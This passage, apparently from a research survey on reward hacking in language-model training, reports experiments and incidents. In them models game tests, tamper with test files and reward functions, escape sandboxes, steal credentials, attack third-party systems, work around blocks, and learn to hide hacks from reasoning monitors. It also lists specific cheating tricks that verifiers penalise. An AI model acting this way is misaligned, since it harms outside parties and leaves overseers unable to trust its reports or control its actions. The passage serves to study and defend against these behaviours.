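Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on competition programming problems with the same three hacks. They removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. They also trained a control group using the same RL with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more training.

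With the hacks described in the prompt, all four models learned to use them in most settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then ran tests for bad behaviour in other situations, including one that measures whether the model will frame a colleague. These are percentages for some of the models that learned to hack:

| Model | Source of the hacks | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague |
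|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | prompt | 4.0 | 18 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | prompt | 6.4 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | prompt | 4.1 | 4 |
| Olmo 3, 7B, first run | documents | 12.8 | 65 |
| Olmo 3, 7B, second run | documents | 10.0 | 39 |
| Olmo 3, 32B, first run | documents | 6.3 | 25 |
| Olmo 3, 32B, second run | documents | 5.7 | 15 |

The colleague test accounts for most of the effect. Without it, the average in the first 7B run would be about 2.4%. Two runs of the same model differed by 26 points on that test, and the 7B control group drifted slightly towards bad behaviour without any hacking. Unlike in Anthropic's experiments, the documents alone made two of the models worse before RL began.

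The replication therefore supports a weaker claim than the original: hacking can spread into other bad behaviour, but how far it spreads depends heavily on the model and the training. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show a stronger effect. They might be right, but in one set of runs that combined the documents and the prompt by mistake, GPT-OSS-120B behaved significantly better after learning to hack.

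### Hacker-Opus

The second Anthropic experiment used a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran large-scale RL on an Opus-class Claude model, using 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They call the result Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible proxy for a real training run in which the developer made no significant effort to prevent and detect hacks.

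Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training environments, and in simulated security tests it went much further, breaking out of its sandbox, stealing credentials and attacking other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Qi and colleagues modelled some of these tests on real incidents from 2026. In one, they told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the test was off limits. It attacked a third party's systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking a company but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus then attacked that company.

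The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Models in both Anthropic experiments acted against efforts to monitor them.

The checkpoint from before the hacking stage never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. This before-and-after comparison, which is missing for most large models, makes the RL a very likely cause of the attacks. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the hacking, because Hacker-Opus also had more RL of every kind than its starting checkpoint. A better control would be a copy of that checkpoint trained for as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments, similar to the control in the open-model experiment.

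Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not score highly. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. They call such a model a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". OpenAI similarly defines reward-seeking as forming beliefs about the grader and acting on what it seems to reward.

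Unlike the model in the 2025 experiment, this one did not sabotage research. The two studies used different models, environments and ways of introducing the hacks, and any of these could explain the difference. The 2025 prompt may have made hacking an act of disobedience, and the model could then have learned to disobey even without a grader. Learning only to satisfy graders would not lead a model to misbehave when nothing is being scored.

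That pattern makes the fault hard to find. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment tests barely detect anything wrong with Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its production models also gave no warning of the misconduct that later surfaced in security evaluations. Anthropic has since added a test that uses a security exercise that can be solved only by breaking the rules.

### Were the environments too easy to hack?

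An obvious objection is that the experimenters picked environments with known holes, whereas a careful developer would close them. If ordinary training offers few chances to hack, Hacker-Opus shows what a careless developer could produce and not much about the models people use. The hacking rates of ordinary models from 2026 are a partial test of this. Most of those below come from Rogero, and the figures for impossible tasks come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card:

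| Model | Tasks | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early version of MirrorCode (METR) | attempts that tried to hack | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro (Cursor) | successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | impossible coding problems | attempts that hacked | 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | impossible coding problems | attempts that hacked | 37.5% |
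| Various coding agents | sessions with real users (Transluce) | severe cheating | nearly 2% |

These numbers measure different things. The 45% comes from impossible problems, which an agent can pass only by cheating, so it doesn't describe conduct on normal work. The 63% covers only successful attempts and depends on an auditing model's verdicts. The figure from real users is probably the best guide to everyday use. It is far lower than the others, though it includes only flagrant or highly consequential cases. Even so, the table shows that models hack after normal training, despite their developers' precautions.

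Rogero reports that during a training run in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It patched the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the same system. Hackable environments therefore occur in ordinary training without anyone choosing them.

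The motives may be similar too. *Why do models task game* (2026) found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. This looks more like attention to the grader than a fixed bad habit. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over human instructions as training progressed.

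The objection is still right about the amount of misbehaviour, because training on 80 hackable environments can't show what happens when only a few environments in a large collection are hackable. Finding out would require measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for doing that.

Cheating rates may also be falling. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic says biased reasoning has become less common in its production models and suspects better training environments are the reason. It also warns that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

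### Building a verifier that expects cheating

Moonshot designed K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. In some tasks, K3 had to write faster programs for graphics chips, and the verifier compared them with versions written by experts. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the verifier checked that the results were correct and penalised three ways of faking speed: replaying a recorded sequence of operations, storing answers to inputs that were likely to recur, and calculating with less precise numbers. All three lower the measured time without a better algorithm. In web development, K3 got no reward for a project that didn't build or that faked the requested product.

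Penalties like these target known tricks. A more general defence is to check the final state, as Agent World Model does, but the check has to cover everything that matters. In the playlist task, a verifier that checks only for the new song would pass an agent that deleted all the others.

Hidden tests stop an agent from copying the expected answers into its code, but not from using the early exit, which works whatever the tests contain. To catch that, the verifier has to confirm that the expected tests ran, as Kuaishou's environments do. The tests also need to run on a clean machine, in case the agent has changed the test software. A forked copy of the sandbox, which K3's training uses for grading, isn't clean, because it includes anything the agent tampered with.

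*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks on programming problems: hidden tests, a judging model, and a check for edits to the test files. The judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests may still be worth using in training, because a hard-coded answer that the judge misses can still fail them and earn no reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

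Detection has to be very good if a task is hard to solve honestly. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, and a hack always passes unless the verifier catches it. If a caught hack earns 0, hacking has the higher expected reward until the verifier catches 95% of hacks. If a caught hack earns −1, the threshold falls to 47.5%. A penalty therefore makes an imperfect verifier much more useful, but training still reinforces the hacks it misses.

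Models also try to get around blocks. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get the same result. Prompts against hacking have had mixed results. Such a prompt cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%, but on impossible computer-use tasks, such a prompt raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24% to 31.6%.

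### A penalty on the wrong text

Many hacks are easy to spot because the model writes about them in its reasoning. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A verifier could penalise such passages, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that did so by accident. The run was small and not part of any production model. A penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's work was also applied to its written reasoning.

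Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused this increase, because in a comparable run where the grader wasn't given the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

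If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

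Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it honest. Golechha and colleagues never penalised their models for discussing hacks, but some models still learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem. This happened more often with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. A plausible explanation is that a hack changes only a few lines of code, while honest-sounding reasoning fills most of an attempt. A model that changed the code but not the reasoning would then get the reward and stay close to the original.
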